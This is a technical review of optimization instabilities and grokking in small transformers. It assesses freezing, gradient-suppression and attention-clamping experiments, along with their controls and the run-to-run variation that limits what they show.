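With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average covers about the last 1,000 steps, and with 0.98 only about the last 50. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been steady, then suddenly grows a hundredfold. The ratio $|g_t|/\sqrt{u_t}$ jumps from 1 to about 30 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but only to about 7 with 0.98. A high $\beta_2$ therefore allows oversized steps just after the gradient grows.

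Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, measured this ratio layer by layer in networks that learn to match images with captions. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight iterations after the ratio jumped in the patch projection. They estimated a 1% probability that a spike would follow such a jump by chance. The ratio in other layers did not predict the spikes. The ratio is a better warning sign than a gradient spike alone because it measures how far the optimizer's estimate of a layer's gradient size is off, and because the researchers also tested it in other layers.

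Lowering $\beta_2$ also removed the spikes in their networks. The setting applies to every layer, including the patch projection, so it may work by preventing oversized steps there. If the patch projection supplies most of the gradient's norm, as Kumar and colleagues found, then it may also be the layer that mainly triggers clipping of the whole gradient.

Wortsman and colleagues also used something close to a very short freeze. When they trained with 16-bit numbers, gradients sometimes became too large to represent, often in the patch projection. When this happened, they skipped the update for the affected weight matrix but still updated the rest of the network. They point out that skipping updates often enough has the same result as the freeze that Chen and colleagues used.

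The pattern is different in language models. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes an eight-layer transformer whose training had seven loss spikes. Before each spike, the running averages had shrunk in the token embedding and in the value matrices across the attention layers. The spikes started when the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, stayed above $2/\eta$. This is the same kind of limit as in the two-parameter model, and it also applies to the whole network. Here too, lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes rarer.

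The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim, that in vision transformers the first oversized steps probably occur in the patch projection and that preventing them makes training more stable. Learning in that layer does not inevitably cause spikes, because De Plaen and colleagues kept training it without them. An experimenter could test the narrow claim directly by lowering $\beta_2$ only for the patch projection, and then only for the other layers. If only the first change removed the spikes, this would be much stronger evidence than the freeze, and the layer could keep learning.

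### Accuracy collapse after grokking

In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) studied an instability that occurs after grokking, when the network has already learned to generalize. Their transformer has one layer and no normalization, and it learns to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The Muon optimizer trains the attention and MLP matrices, which they call the hidden matrices. AdamW trains the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer.

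Muon rescales its updates to nearly the same size however small the gradient is, so the hidden matrices keep changing even when the training loss is around one ten-millionth. In the main setting, the networks passed 95% test accuracy after about 5,400 steps. Later their accuracy repeatedly collapsed, to as low as 16%, and recovered. Networks trained entirely with AdamW also collapsed in several settings, so Muon is not the only possible cause.

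To find the weights responsible for a collapse in one run, Janati and colleagues restarted the run from step 44,000, about 700 steps before the collapse, and froze different parts of the network until step 46,000. They defined a collapse as training accuracy falling below 90%.

| Part frozen from step 44,000 | First collapse |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two control runs) | 44,700 and 44,710 |
| Position embedding | 44,760 |
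| Token embedding | 44,910 |
| Token and position embeddings | 45,290 |
| Unembedding | none |
| Both embeddings and unembedding | none |
| Hidden matrices | none |

Unlike the patch-projection experiment, this comparison includes a control freeze of almost the same size. The token embedding has 14,592 weights and the unembedding has 14,464. Freezing the token embedding, the control, delayed the collapse by 200 steps, while freezing the unembedding prevented it for the whole window. All of these branches continue a single run, so the comparison doesn't measure variation between seeds.

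Freezing the hidden matrices also prevented the collapse. The collapse apparently requires changes in both the representation (the final vector that the earlier layers produce) and the unembedding applied to it.

In a second experiment, Janati and colleagues traced the collapse in accuracy to a change in the unembedding. In five runs with different seeds, they saved the network immediately before and after the update at which accuracy collapsed, then swapped parts between the two versions. The old unembedding applied to the new representation still classified 91% to 100% of test examples correctly, while the new unembedding applied to the old representation classified only 1% to 67% correctly. The new representation was still usable, since a new linear decoder fitted only to training examples reached at least 98.2% test accuracy on collapsed networks from all five runs.

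They could even say which part of the change mattered. Let $h$ be the new representation of an example, $\mu$ its average over the training set, and $\Delta W$ the change in the unembedding. The scores then change by

$$\Delta z = \Delta W\,(h-\mu) + \Delta W\,\mu .$$

The second term is the same for every example. By the time of the collapse, the average vector had grown to a length of more than 10,000, so a small $\Delta W$ shifted all the scores by a large amount. Adding only this second term reproduced the accuracy of the collapsed networks to within 0.33 points. The update also overshot, since a step one hundredth the size would have lowered the loss.

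This also explains why freezing the hidden matrices works. Their movement can make the average vector grow, and the unembedding's movement then turns that growth into wrong answers. Gradients alone would have been a poor guide to this, because flagging the layers by gradient growth would have picked out only the hidden matrices. In a run that the researchers measured at every step, the hidden matrices' gradient grew about fourfold in the 600 steps before the collapse, while the combined gradient of the embeddings and unembedding grew 2.6-fold.

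### Timing the freeze and finding its limits

Janati and colleagues wanted to prevent the collapse without slowing grokking, so they froze parts of the model only after it had grokked. In most runs, a program froze both embeddings and the unembedding 2,000 steps after the first of five consecutive evaluations at or above 95% test accuracy. In one run, they chose the step by hand. The hidden matrices continued to train. The frozen parts had already been trained, unlike the frozen patch projection, so the experiment tests only whether the collapse requires further changes to them.

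The freeze worked well in the one-layer networks. In five runs covering four variations of the task and the network, none of the 4,519 evaluations after grokking fell below 95%. In a separate comparison over five seeds, the frozen runs never fell below 95%, while each unfrozen run did so between 137 and 321 times.

Freezing only the unembedding left some failures. In a long run, 18 of 936 evaluations were below 95%, and the lowest was 83%. Freezing the embeddings as well, from the same step, removed these failures. The 2,000-step experiment had shown no collapse with only the unembedding frozen, but it was too short to reveal the remaining failures. In a four-layer network, freezing the embeddings and unembedding reduced the number of evaluations below 90% from 1,353 to 66 out of 1,738. The remaining failures arose when only the hidden matrices could change.

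Calculating the loss more accurately also prevented the collapse, without freezing any layers. The gradients of the loss with respect to the scores should add up to zero over all possible answers. When the loss is tiny, rounding errors make the sum nonzero. The resulting error is the same for all answers, but AdamW turns it into different changes for different answers. When Janati and colleagues switched to a more accurate formula at step 6,000, none of the five networks collapsed by step 100,000, although all five had collapsed with the standard formula. Correcting only the gradients of the final, harmful update didn't help, so the conditions for the collapse had built up earlier. Making training gentler by reducing Muon's learning rate tenfold didn't prevent the collapse either.

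Where the failure started also depended on the architecture. Four new networks had a normalization step before the attention block, the MLP and the unembedding, and used the accurate loss from the start, but all four still collapsed after grokking. The harmful update was in their embeddings, so freezing the unembedding, as the first networks suggested, would have targeted the wrong part. Swapping the unembedding changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, while keeping the old embeddings left it at 97.9% or higher.

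A related failure occurs in ordinary language models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that looked healthy for most of training and then diverged for good, as the scores from the output layer grew too large for low-precision arithmetic. When only the output layer's precision was changed, training failed earliest with the lowest precision, failed later with the usual mixed precision, and stayed stable across five seeds with full 32-bit precision. Using a simpler optimizer for the output layer alone also prevented the failure, but so did a penalty on large scores, which changes the loss for the whole network.

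The precision experiment is better evidence than a freeze for where the instability starts, because intervening on one layer could make the failure happen earlier as well as prevent it. A general stabilizing effect on training would explain only the prevention.

### Stopping an event and blocking a capability

The Muon study provides stronger evidence than the patch-projection study about where an instability starts. Chen, Xie and He found a difference in timing between layers and showed that a freeze helped. Janati and colleagues used a control of matching size, exchanged parts across one update, and explained how that update caused damage. The exchange is the most persuasive of these, though it involves no freezing. Neither study began with layer curvature or compared flagged and control freezes over many seeds, and both deal with events that a researcher wants to avoid.

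This last point limits what a successful freeze can show. How far any result supports a claim about place depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{the event depends on this layer in particular})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{it does not})} .$$

An instability needs several conditions at once, such as large steps, high curvature and outdated running averages. Removing any one of them can stop it, and many interventions throughout the network do this. Freezing a layer is therefore fairly likely to stop an instability even if it started elsewhere, so a successful freeze is only weak evidence that it started in the frozen layer.

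The same is true of interventions on the data. Engineers often deal with a spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches that came before the spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the skipped batches caused no spikes when researchers fed them in again later. The batches had been harmful only in combination with the network's state at the time. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping batches only postponed the next spike.

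Freezing results are in some ways easier to interpret for a capability than for an instability. Networks can often learn a task by another route, as they did when Singh and colleagues left only one of eight heads available for induction, so there are fewer ready explanations if freezing one layer blocks the capability and a matched control freeze does not. A capability also leaves a working mechanism in the finished network, where a researcher can look for it and check whether it has moved. An instability leaves only damaged weights, and perhaps not even those after a recovery. Even for a capability, though, the frozen network may have failed because it lacked the capacity to learn the task.

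A freeze that fails to prevent an instability can be more informative than one that succeeds. In the one-layer network, freezing the unembedding prevented the collapse, but freezing the token embedding did not, even though it removed about as many weights from training. This shows that the collapse does not require the token embedding to change, and that freezing the unembedding did not prevent the collapse by reducing the number of weights being trained.

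## Suppressing curvature-linked update directions before grokking

Grokking adds a capability, unlike the accuracy collapses that can follow it, and it has a clear transition time. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) measured a curvature-related quantity that rises before networks generalize, then retrained the networks while weakening most of the gradient. This resembles freezing a layer, but it weakens updates along directions in the space of all weights instead of fixing the weights of one layer.

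The networks are two-layer transformers with four heads per layer and about 290,000 weights. They receive two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 96 and must output the result of an operation modulo 97. They train on half of all pairs, using AdamW with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Networks grok addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$. On these operations, they have memorized the training pairs by about step 500. Xu defines the transition time as the point when test accuracy reaches 90%, which takes 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average. On $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, test accuracy never exceeds 78%.

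### The commutator defect

Xu's signal measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Take the current weights $\theta$ and two random batches of training examples, $A$ and $B$. One copy of the network takes a step on $A$ and then on $B$, and another copy takes them in the opposite order:

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta-\eta\,g_A(\theta)-\eta\,g_B\big(\theta-\eta\,g_A(\theta)\big), \qquad \theta_{BA} = \theta-\eta\,g_B(\theta)-\eta\,g_A\big(\theta-\eta\,g_B(\theta)\big).$$

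The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta\,g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta\,g_B\rVert}.$$

Curvature enters because the step on $A$ changes the gradient that batch $B$ will produce, by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where $H_B$ is the Hessian of the loss on $B$. Substituting this into both orders leaves

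$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B), \qquad D \approx \frac{\lVert H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

The defect is zero without curvature, but a large defect also requires batches whose loss functions are not just multiples of one another. In the two-parameter model, every batch has the same loss up to a constant factor, so the two terms cancel and the defect stays at zero, to this order of approximation, even as each layer's curvature rises from 0.0001 to 1. The defect can also grow just because gradients shrink, since its numerator contains one gradient factor and its denominator two. Gradients usually shrink after memorization, so a rising defect need not mean that the loss has become more sharply curved.

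Xu took the median defect over nine pairs of batches and dated its onset to the first step at which it was above 20 and more than ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked (four operations with three seeds each), the onset came before the transition, by 600 to 1,600 steps and by 1,117 on average. The defect also rose on the two operations that never generalize, but to at most 47 times its early value, compared with at least 513 times in the runs that grokked. The curves overlap before the transition, so this gap is visible only afterward. Networks trained on the four easier operations without weight decay showed a comparable rise but did not generalize.

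The rise in the defect looks less like a forecast when the learning rate changes. At a rate of 0.001, the defect rises at about step 1,600 and the networks generalize at about step 2,700. At 0.00003, it rises at about step 8,000 and they generalize at about step 136,000. Xu describes this as a warning that covers 95% of training. But the lower rate delayed generalization about fiftyfold and the defect's rise only about fivefold, so at slow rates the rise mostly marks something that happens early in training. Xu also fits a power law between the lead time and the transition time, with an exponent of 1.27. The fit is close partly because the lead time is the transition time minus the step at which the defect rises, which is often much smaller.

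### Keeping 16 directions and weakening the rest

To choose the directions, Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps of an ordinary run, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which each matrix had moved most. There were four matrices in each of the two layers, so this gave 16 directions. The first direction usually accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in a matrix's movement.

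Let the columns of $B$ now be these 16 directions. In a second run, from step 500 onwards, Xu split each gradient into a part along them and a remainder, and weakened the remainder:

$$g_\parallel = BB^\top g, \qquad g_\perp = g-g_\parallel, \qquad g \;\to\; g_\parallel+(1-s)\,g_\perp .$$

With $s=0$ training is normal, and with $s=1$ only the 16 learned directions receive any gradient.

The link with curvature is that the commutator vector $\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$ lies almost entirely outside the learned directions. So does nearly any vector in a space this large, since a random one has only about $\sqrt{16/290{,}000}$, or 0.7%, of its length in a given 16-dimensional subspace. Xu found that the learned subspace contained 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the commutator vector as random subspaces did, so the vector leans slightly toward the learned directions. The remainder $g_\perp$ contains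 most of the commutator vector, but also nearly everything else the network could learn.

Suppression delayed the transition for all four operations. At $s=0.75$ the delay was 600 to 800 steps, or 20% to 25%. At $s=1$, none of the 12 runs generalized. As a control, Xu kept 16 random directions instead of the learned ones. This changed the transition time by fewer than 50 steps at intermediate strengths, but it also prevented grokking at $s=1$. Xu concludes that grokking requires access to specific learned directions.

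The failures at $s=1$ provide little support for that conclusion. Xu says the random control failed because 16 dimensions are too few, and the same explanation fits the learned directions. All 16 lie in attention matrices, so the embeddings, MLPs and output layer received no gradient. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so unless Xu also switched off weight decay, these parts shrank by 0.1% per step, to about 5% of their size after 3,000 steps. A network in that state could hardly keep its memorized answers, let alone learn to generalize.

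### Why the random control may have done nothing

The case for specific directions therefore rests on the intermediate strengths, where only the learned subspace caused a delay. There is a reason to doubt this comparison too. A random subspace contains so little of the gradient that the modified gradient is almost exactly $(1-s)g$, which has the same direction and a shorter length. Adam largely undoes such a change, because it divides by the recent size of the gradients. If every gradient shrinks by a factor $c=1-s$, the running averages $m$ of the gradients and $v$ of their squares shrink too, and the step stays the same:

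$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2\,v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} .$$

The cancellation is incomplete just after step 500, while $v$ still contains the larger gradients from before. For a steady gradient with Xu's optimizer settings and $s=0.75$, this reduces total movement by about as much as 80 ordinary steps would produce, and by less at lower strengths. The tiny constant Adam adds to the denominator matters only if the gradients are also tiny. So we would expect a control that does nothing else to cause a shift of about a few dozen steps.

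Gradient clipping, which Xu set at a length of 1, complicates this slightly. If the clipping came before the suppression, the factor $c$ is the same at every step and cancels as above. If it came afterwards, the effect at $s=0.75$ depends on the original length of the gradient:

| Original length | Change relative to the untouched run | Does Adam cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shortened to a quarter | Yes |
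| Between 1 and 4 | Shortened by a factor that varies from step to step | Only partly |
| Above 4 | None, because clipping gives both a length of 1 | Nothing to cancel |

In the middle row, batches with large gradients count somewhat more than they would in an unmodified run. The control still reweights batches rather than removing any particular direction.

Xu's learning-rate experiments support this reading. The transition time was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so if the control had cut nearly all updates to a quarter of their length, it should have delayed grokking by thousands of steps. The comparison is not exact, because lowering the learning rate also weakens AdamW's weight decay.

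The same cancellation changes what the main experiment tested. We can rewrite the modified gradient as

$$g_\parallel+(1-s)\,g_\perp = (1-s)\left(g_\perp+\frac{g_\parallel}{1-s}\right).$$

Adam largely cancels the factor in front, so suppression at $s=0.75$ is nearly the same as amplifying the gradient fourfold along the learned directions. The embeddings, MLPs and output layer train almost normally because no learned direction lies in them. The delay then means that amplifying the attention gradient along its main directions slows grokking. Random directions contain 0.7% of the gradient's length, and the same amplification would raise this to about 3%, which is unlikely to have a visible effect.

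The two subspaces may therefore have differed only in how much of the gradient they contained. A better control would use directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned directions do. Xu could also have applied the suppression to Adam's output, where the optimizer cannot undo it.

### Which directions are necessary?

Xu summarizes the experiment as confirming necessity, on the grounds that "constraining motion along the execution manifold prevents generalization", where the execution manifold is the learned subspace. But the formula keeps motion along that subspace and removes everything else. At $s=1$ the networks still received the full gradient along the learned directions, and they failed. This shows that learning along those directions was not sufficient. Whether it was necessary requires the opposite intervention:

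$$g \;\to\; g_\perp+(1-s)\,g_\parallel .$$

One version of the claim in the paper's abstract, that the gradient outside the learned directions is necessary, fits the formula. That version is correct but weak, because "outside" covers all but 16 of about 290,000 dimensions.

In later work, Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, argues that the dominant directions mainly carry memorization and that the generalizing solution lies outside them. This agrees better with the formula, and also with the idea that amplifying the dominant directions slows grokking. The networks in that paper learn two or three operations at once. Xu repeated the suppression at finer strengths, with a single seed. For addition and multiplication together, the results were:

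| Share of $g_\perp$ removed | Step at which addition generalized |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14,100 |
| 1% | 18,100 |
| 3% | 23,500 |
| 7% | 42,600 |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | not within 50,000 steps |
| 50% | 36,900 |

Xu suggests that removing half of the remainder forces training onto an alternative route to generalization. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain part of this pattern, since the transition time of untouched runs had a standard deviation of about 2,600 steps across seeds. If Adam cancels the overall scale, removing 1% of the remainder amplifies the learned directions by only 1%, and it is hard to see why this would cause a 4,000-step delay.

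Even runs with the same seed differed. In the three-operation networks, two untouched runs with the same seed and weight decay generalized on addition at steps 30,500 and 25,600. In the two-operation networks, Xu reports that a strength of 0.25 delayed the transition from 13,900 to 23,700 steps, but a run with the same seed and 25% removed didn't generalize within 50,000 steps. Variation of this size is unlikely to produce a threefold delay, but it makes a precise threshold near 10% doubtful.

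### Pushing along the commutator direction

If a growing defect causes grokking, artificially increasing the defect should make grokking happen earlier. Xu tested this on addition by moving the weights along the commutator vector every 50 steps, starting at step 500, with kicks 50, 100, 200 or 500 times as long as a gradient step. Control runs received kicks of the same length in random directions. All 27 runs generalized at about step 3,200, as usual. The 27 runs were probably three seeds each of an untouched condition and of the four kick strengths in both kinds of direction, which would mean that only 12 runs received kicks along the commutator vector.

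Xu concludes that a growing defect is not sufficient to cause grokking. That follows only if the kicks made the defect grow, and moving along the commutator vector doesn't guarantee this. The kicks may also have been small. If a gradient step means the learning rate times the clipped gradient, its length is at most 0.001, so the longest kick was at most 0.5. An Adam step that moves each of the 290,000 weights by 0.001 has a length of 0.54. On that reading, even the longest kicks added no more than the length of one such Adam step every fifty steps.

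Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found different results on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck, a network predicts how deeply nested each parenthesis in a string is. The SCAN network has about 1.5 million weights and 2,048 training examples, and the Dyck network has about 150,000 weights and 50 training examples. The defect rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in 14 of 15 Dyck runs. In the other two runs, it either never met the onset criterion or did not meet it before generalization.

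| Intervention | Dyck: transition time | SCAN: transition time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 9,500 to 17,500 |
| One large kick along the commutator direction | 1,500 | not reached |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | about 40% sooner | 8,500 |
| Removing the gradient outside the learned directions | 4,500 | 28,500 |
| Penalizing the gradient outside the learned directions | later | not reached |

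Xu infers that the defect plays a causal role whose strength depends on the task. But several of these differences are no larger than those between ordinary runs. In the same paper, untouched SCAN networks with the same learning rate generalized after 6,500, 7,000 and 7,200 steps, sooner than the run that noise supposedly accelerated. Untouched Dyck networks took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so the 4,500 steps taken under suppression fall within the ordinary range.

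Xu also overstates the speedup on SCAN, giving it as 32% relative to the fastest baseline seed, although 8,500 steps is only about 11% less than 9,500. The kick on Dyck and the suppression on SCAN are more convincing. The kick produced a faster transition than any of the three untouched seeds, and the suppression produced a much slower one. But Xu describes no random-subspace control for either task, so the slower transition could again be a general effect of restricting the gradient.

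### Changing what attention looks at

A more direct way to intervene on attention is to control which tokens it selects. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) does this in a one-layer, one-head transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The input is a start token, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. Only the two numbers determine the answer, so the ideal attention pattern $\alpha^*$ puts half its weight on each.

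Hidajat and colleagues argue that grokking is slow because the MLP memorizes the training pairs before attention has found this pattern. Once the training loss is close to zero, almost no gradient reaches the attention scores. They therefore added a penalty for the distance between the actual pattern $\alpha$ and the ideal one:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha^*\,\|\,\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \ell_j} = \alpha_j-\alpha^*_j .$$

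Here $\ell_j$ is the attention score for token $j$ before the softmax, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the training loss, so attention keeps learning after memorization. A stronger penalty made grokking come earlier. The delay was roughly proportional to $1/\beta$ until it reached a minimum. Applying the penalty only briefly at the start worked almost as well as keeping it on. The network also generalized far earlier when Hidajat and colleagues clamped attention to the ideal pattern.

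As in the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, the lack of the supplied part had apparently been holding back the rest of the network. When Hidajat and colleagues instead forced attention onto the uninformative tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance, even when they held the size of the MLP's weights in the range that normally allows generalization. This second result is less informative, because attention is the only path by which the two numbers can reach the equals sign, and the intervention blocks it. The model also has only one head, so no other head could take over the function. The experiment therefore shows that generalization needs a usable attention pattern, but not that the delay in a larger transformer comes from one particular layer or head.

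### What a test by layer would need

Xu's defect is a single number for the whole network, so it can suggest when a transition is approaching but not where. The underlying vector has one entry for each weight, which makes a separate value for each layer possible. The part belonging to layer $\ell$ is approximately

$$\delta_\ell \approx \eta^2\sum_m\left(H_B^{\ell m}g_A^m-H_A^{\ell m}g_B^m\right),$$

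where $m$ runs over all layers. It includes the cross terms between layers that layer curvature leaves out. For the same reason, one layer's value can rise because the gradient of another layer has changed.

Xu came closest to flagging a layer in the multi-task paper, using a different statistic, the size of $W_QW_K-W_KW_Q$ for each layer's query and key weights. In all six multi-task runs, its peak was 1.6 to 2.4 times as high in the first layer as in the second, but with a single operation the ratio was only about 1.1. The statistic is a questionable way to flag a layer, because attention scores depend only on $W_QW_K^\top$. Multiplying both matrices by the same rotation within each head leaves every score unchanged but alters the statistic. Xu also did not intervene on the two layers separately. In the Dyck network, the statistic would not have singled out a head, since all four heads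 of the layer that Xu examined changed together.

To test layers separately, an experimenter could restrict the suppression to one attention matrix, such as the first layer's query matrix, which has $128\times128 = 16{,}384$ weights, less than 6% of the network. The rest of the network would keep learning even at $s=1$, so a failure to grok would be more informative than in Xu's experiment. The experimenter would have to apply the suppression to Adam's update and switch off weight decay in the suppressed directions. The control would be the same intervention on the second layer's query matrix, repeated over many seeds.

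Random directions would also be a more useful control here. Two of them contain only about 1% of the length of a typical update to this matrix, so keeping only those two would be almost the same as freezing it. If the network then failed to grok, but still grokked on time when it kept the two learned directions, that would be evidence that the learned directions matter for what this matrix contributes. If it grokked on time in both cases, learning in this matrix after step 500 would not have been necessary.

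## Freezing the input or output layer of small transformers

In February 2026, Billa published an experiment that froze whole transformer layers early in training, before the network had learned several hard tasks. It compares a flagged layer with an unflagged one of the same size, so its design is closer to the complete test than anything described so far. However, the results are too noisy to settle the question.

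The networks are small transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each one learns eight tasks at once: copying digits, reversing them, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Every task has three levels of difficulty, and the hardest addition problems have three digits. Billa counts a task as learned from the first step at which accuracy is above a threshold and stays there for at least five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the network).

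### RankMe and the early collapse

Billa flagged layers with RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a layer's representations effectively use. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed it for judging vision networks trained without labels. To compute it, feed many inputs through the network and stack the vectors that one layer produces into a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of this matrix measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

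$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4, and a single nonzero value gives 1. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2, because one direction dominates.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name RankMe, but for a version computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These are proportional to the squares of the singular values when the vectors average zero. The last example would score only 1.2 with this version, so RankMe values from different papers are not directly comparable. Even when the formula is the same, Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs that use the same training method.

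In Billa's networks, RankMe fell steeply within the first few hundred steps, reached a floor that depended on the task, and then partly recovered. The networks learned the easy tasks during this fall and the hard ones only after the recovery began. For modular arithmetic the floor was about 2 at every network size, which fits the fact that remainders can be arranged around a circle.

The collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of eight tasks and four network sizes, each with at least four layers. In the four-layer network, for example, RankMe on modular arithmetic fell to 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Billa interprets this to mean that a network settles its output representations first and then adjusts the earlier layers to support them. If so, freezing the last layer during the collapse should disrupt learning more than freezing the first.

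Billa did not use curvature to choose the layer, but did track the top eigenvalue of the Hessian and the rank of the gradient covariance, which measures how many directions the gradients of different examples spread over. The Hessian eigenvalue was a single number for the whole network, so it could not have been used to identify a layer. In the smallest network, RankMe changed before a task was learned in 86% of cases, compared with about 50% for the gradient covariance rank and 17% for the Hessian eigenvalue, which was noisy and tended to lag. Billa considers only RankMe a reliable early sign, and only for hard tasks. The local learning coefficient, which Wang and colleagues refined for single heads, rose together with accuracy when Billa estimated it for the whole network.

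### Why the most collapsed layer may not be the cause

RankMe is computed from a layer's activations, which depend on every earlier layer. If each layer adds a little to the residual stream along the same direction, that direction becomes more dominant with depth, so RankMe is lowest in the last layer even though no layer has changed more than the others.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports that while a shallow transformer's loss is stuck on a plateau, the vectors of different tokens become nearly parallel. This collapse is in a different place from the bottleneck, which is the slow learning of the right attention pattern. Intervening directly on attention changed both the length of the plateau and the severity of the collapse, so the collapse was at least partly caused by attention not yet having learned that pattern.

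Some theoretical work supports the idea that weights near the output learn first. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer in which the outer parameters account for almost all of the early fall in loss, and learning shifts mainly to the attention parameters only later. But this difference is between kinds of weights within one layer. Each layer Billa froze contains both attention and MLP weights, so the theory doesn't predict which of two complete layers should matter more.

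Li and colleagues found a similar early collapse in larger language models, OLMo and Pythia, followed by an expansion and then a second compression. The intermediate layers went through the same sequence as the last layer. The first collapse coincided with the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. This timing matters for Billa's experiment, which intervened during the warmup.

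### The freeze

Billa froze one of the two transformer layers in the smallest network from step 0 to step 1,000, then trained the whole network normally. The second layer is the flagged layer because it is next to the output, and freezing the first layer is the control. The two layers are nearly identical in size. The network reads single characters from a vocabulary of only 41, so its embeddings are tiny and each layer holds almost half of the weights.

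The untouched run in this experiment learned three-digit addition at step 19,500. The paper's main table lists an untouched run of the same network that learned it at step 7,500. The results look quite different depending on which of these runs serves as the baseline:

| Run | Learned three-digit addition at step | Change from 19,500 | Change from 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (output-facing) layer frozen | 33,500 | +14,000 | +26,000 |
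| First (input-facing) layer frozen | 11,500 | −8,000 | +4,000 |

In the freeze experiment, freezing the flagged layer delayed the transition by 14,000 steps relative to the untouched run, while the control freeze brought it forward by 8,000. These differences from the untouched run look like a confirmation. Specificity, measured as the difference between the two frozen runs, is 22,000 steps.

When Billa repeated the experiment with another seed, freezing the first layer no longer helped. The network learned addition later whichever layer was frozen, as one would expect if freezing either layer simply interferes with learning. In a six-layer network, the effects had no consistent direction. The experiments included only five freeze runs in total.

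The two-layer network was also too shallow to be among the 32 combinations that showed the deepest collapse near the output. Billa therefore took the flag from deeper networks and applied it to the two-layer network, which was used for the main freeze. The six-layer network matched the original observation better, but its results were the least clear.

### How far apart two untouched runs can be

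The two untouched runs differ by 12,000 steps, almost as much as the delay from freezing the second layer and more than the speedup from freezing the first. If the run from the main table is the baseline, the speedup becomes a delay of 4,000 steps.

The comparison between the two frozen runs doesn't depend on a baseline, but each of them is still a single run. Suppose that freezing had no effect whatever, that transition times vary between runs along a bell curve, and that the two untouched runs differ only by chance. The probability that two other runs would differ by at least 22,000 steps in either direction, given that the only guide to the spread is one pair 12,000 steps apart, can be judged from the ratio of the two differences. A ratio at least this large turns up with probability

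$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{22{,}000}{12{,}000}\right) \approx 0.32 .$$

So a difference like this would not be surprising even if neither freeze had any effect. The calculation is rough because a single pair of runs gives a poor estimate of the spread, and this uncertainty is the main problem. The untouched runs may also have differed in some setting besides the seed, in which case the true spread could be smaller.

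Transition times may not follow a bell curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied many transformers that learned addition and differed only in their seeds. At many network sizes, their performance on numbers longer than those in training fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. This result concerns final performance, not timing, but if timing in Billa's networks is similarly split, moving from one cluster to the other could look like a large effect of freezing. Researchers would need to know the distribution of transition times before deciding how many seeds a convincing test needs.

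Billa's way of measuring the transition adds a little to the differences between runs. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart until step 10,000 and 500 steps apart after that. Five checkpoints in a row therefore span 400 steps early in training but 2,000 later, so a network whose accuracy wavers around the threshold has to be steady for longer if it learns late. This could widen some of the gaps, though probably not by 12,000 steps.

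### What a freeze during warmup changes

If the 14,000-step delay in Billa's first seed is real, lost training time alone cannot explain it. The second layer was frozen for only 1,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising. If the rate rose linearly from zero, the layer missed the equivalent of about 500 steps at the full rate. In the two-parameter model, a freeze from the start delayed the transition by less than the length of the freeze.

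One candidate is the warmup itself, which keeps updates small while the weights are still random and the optimizer has little information about the gradients. A layer released at step 1,000 still has its random starting weights but begins training at the full learning rate. The freeze therefore removed the layer's warmup along with its early learning. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give the released layer its own warmup, or freeze it for 1,000 steps after the warmup has ended.

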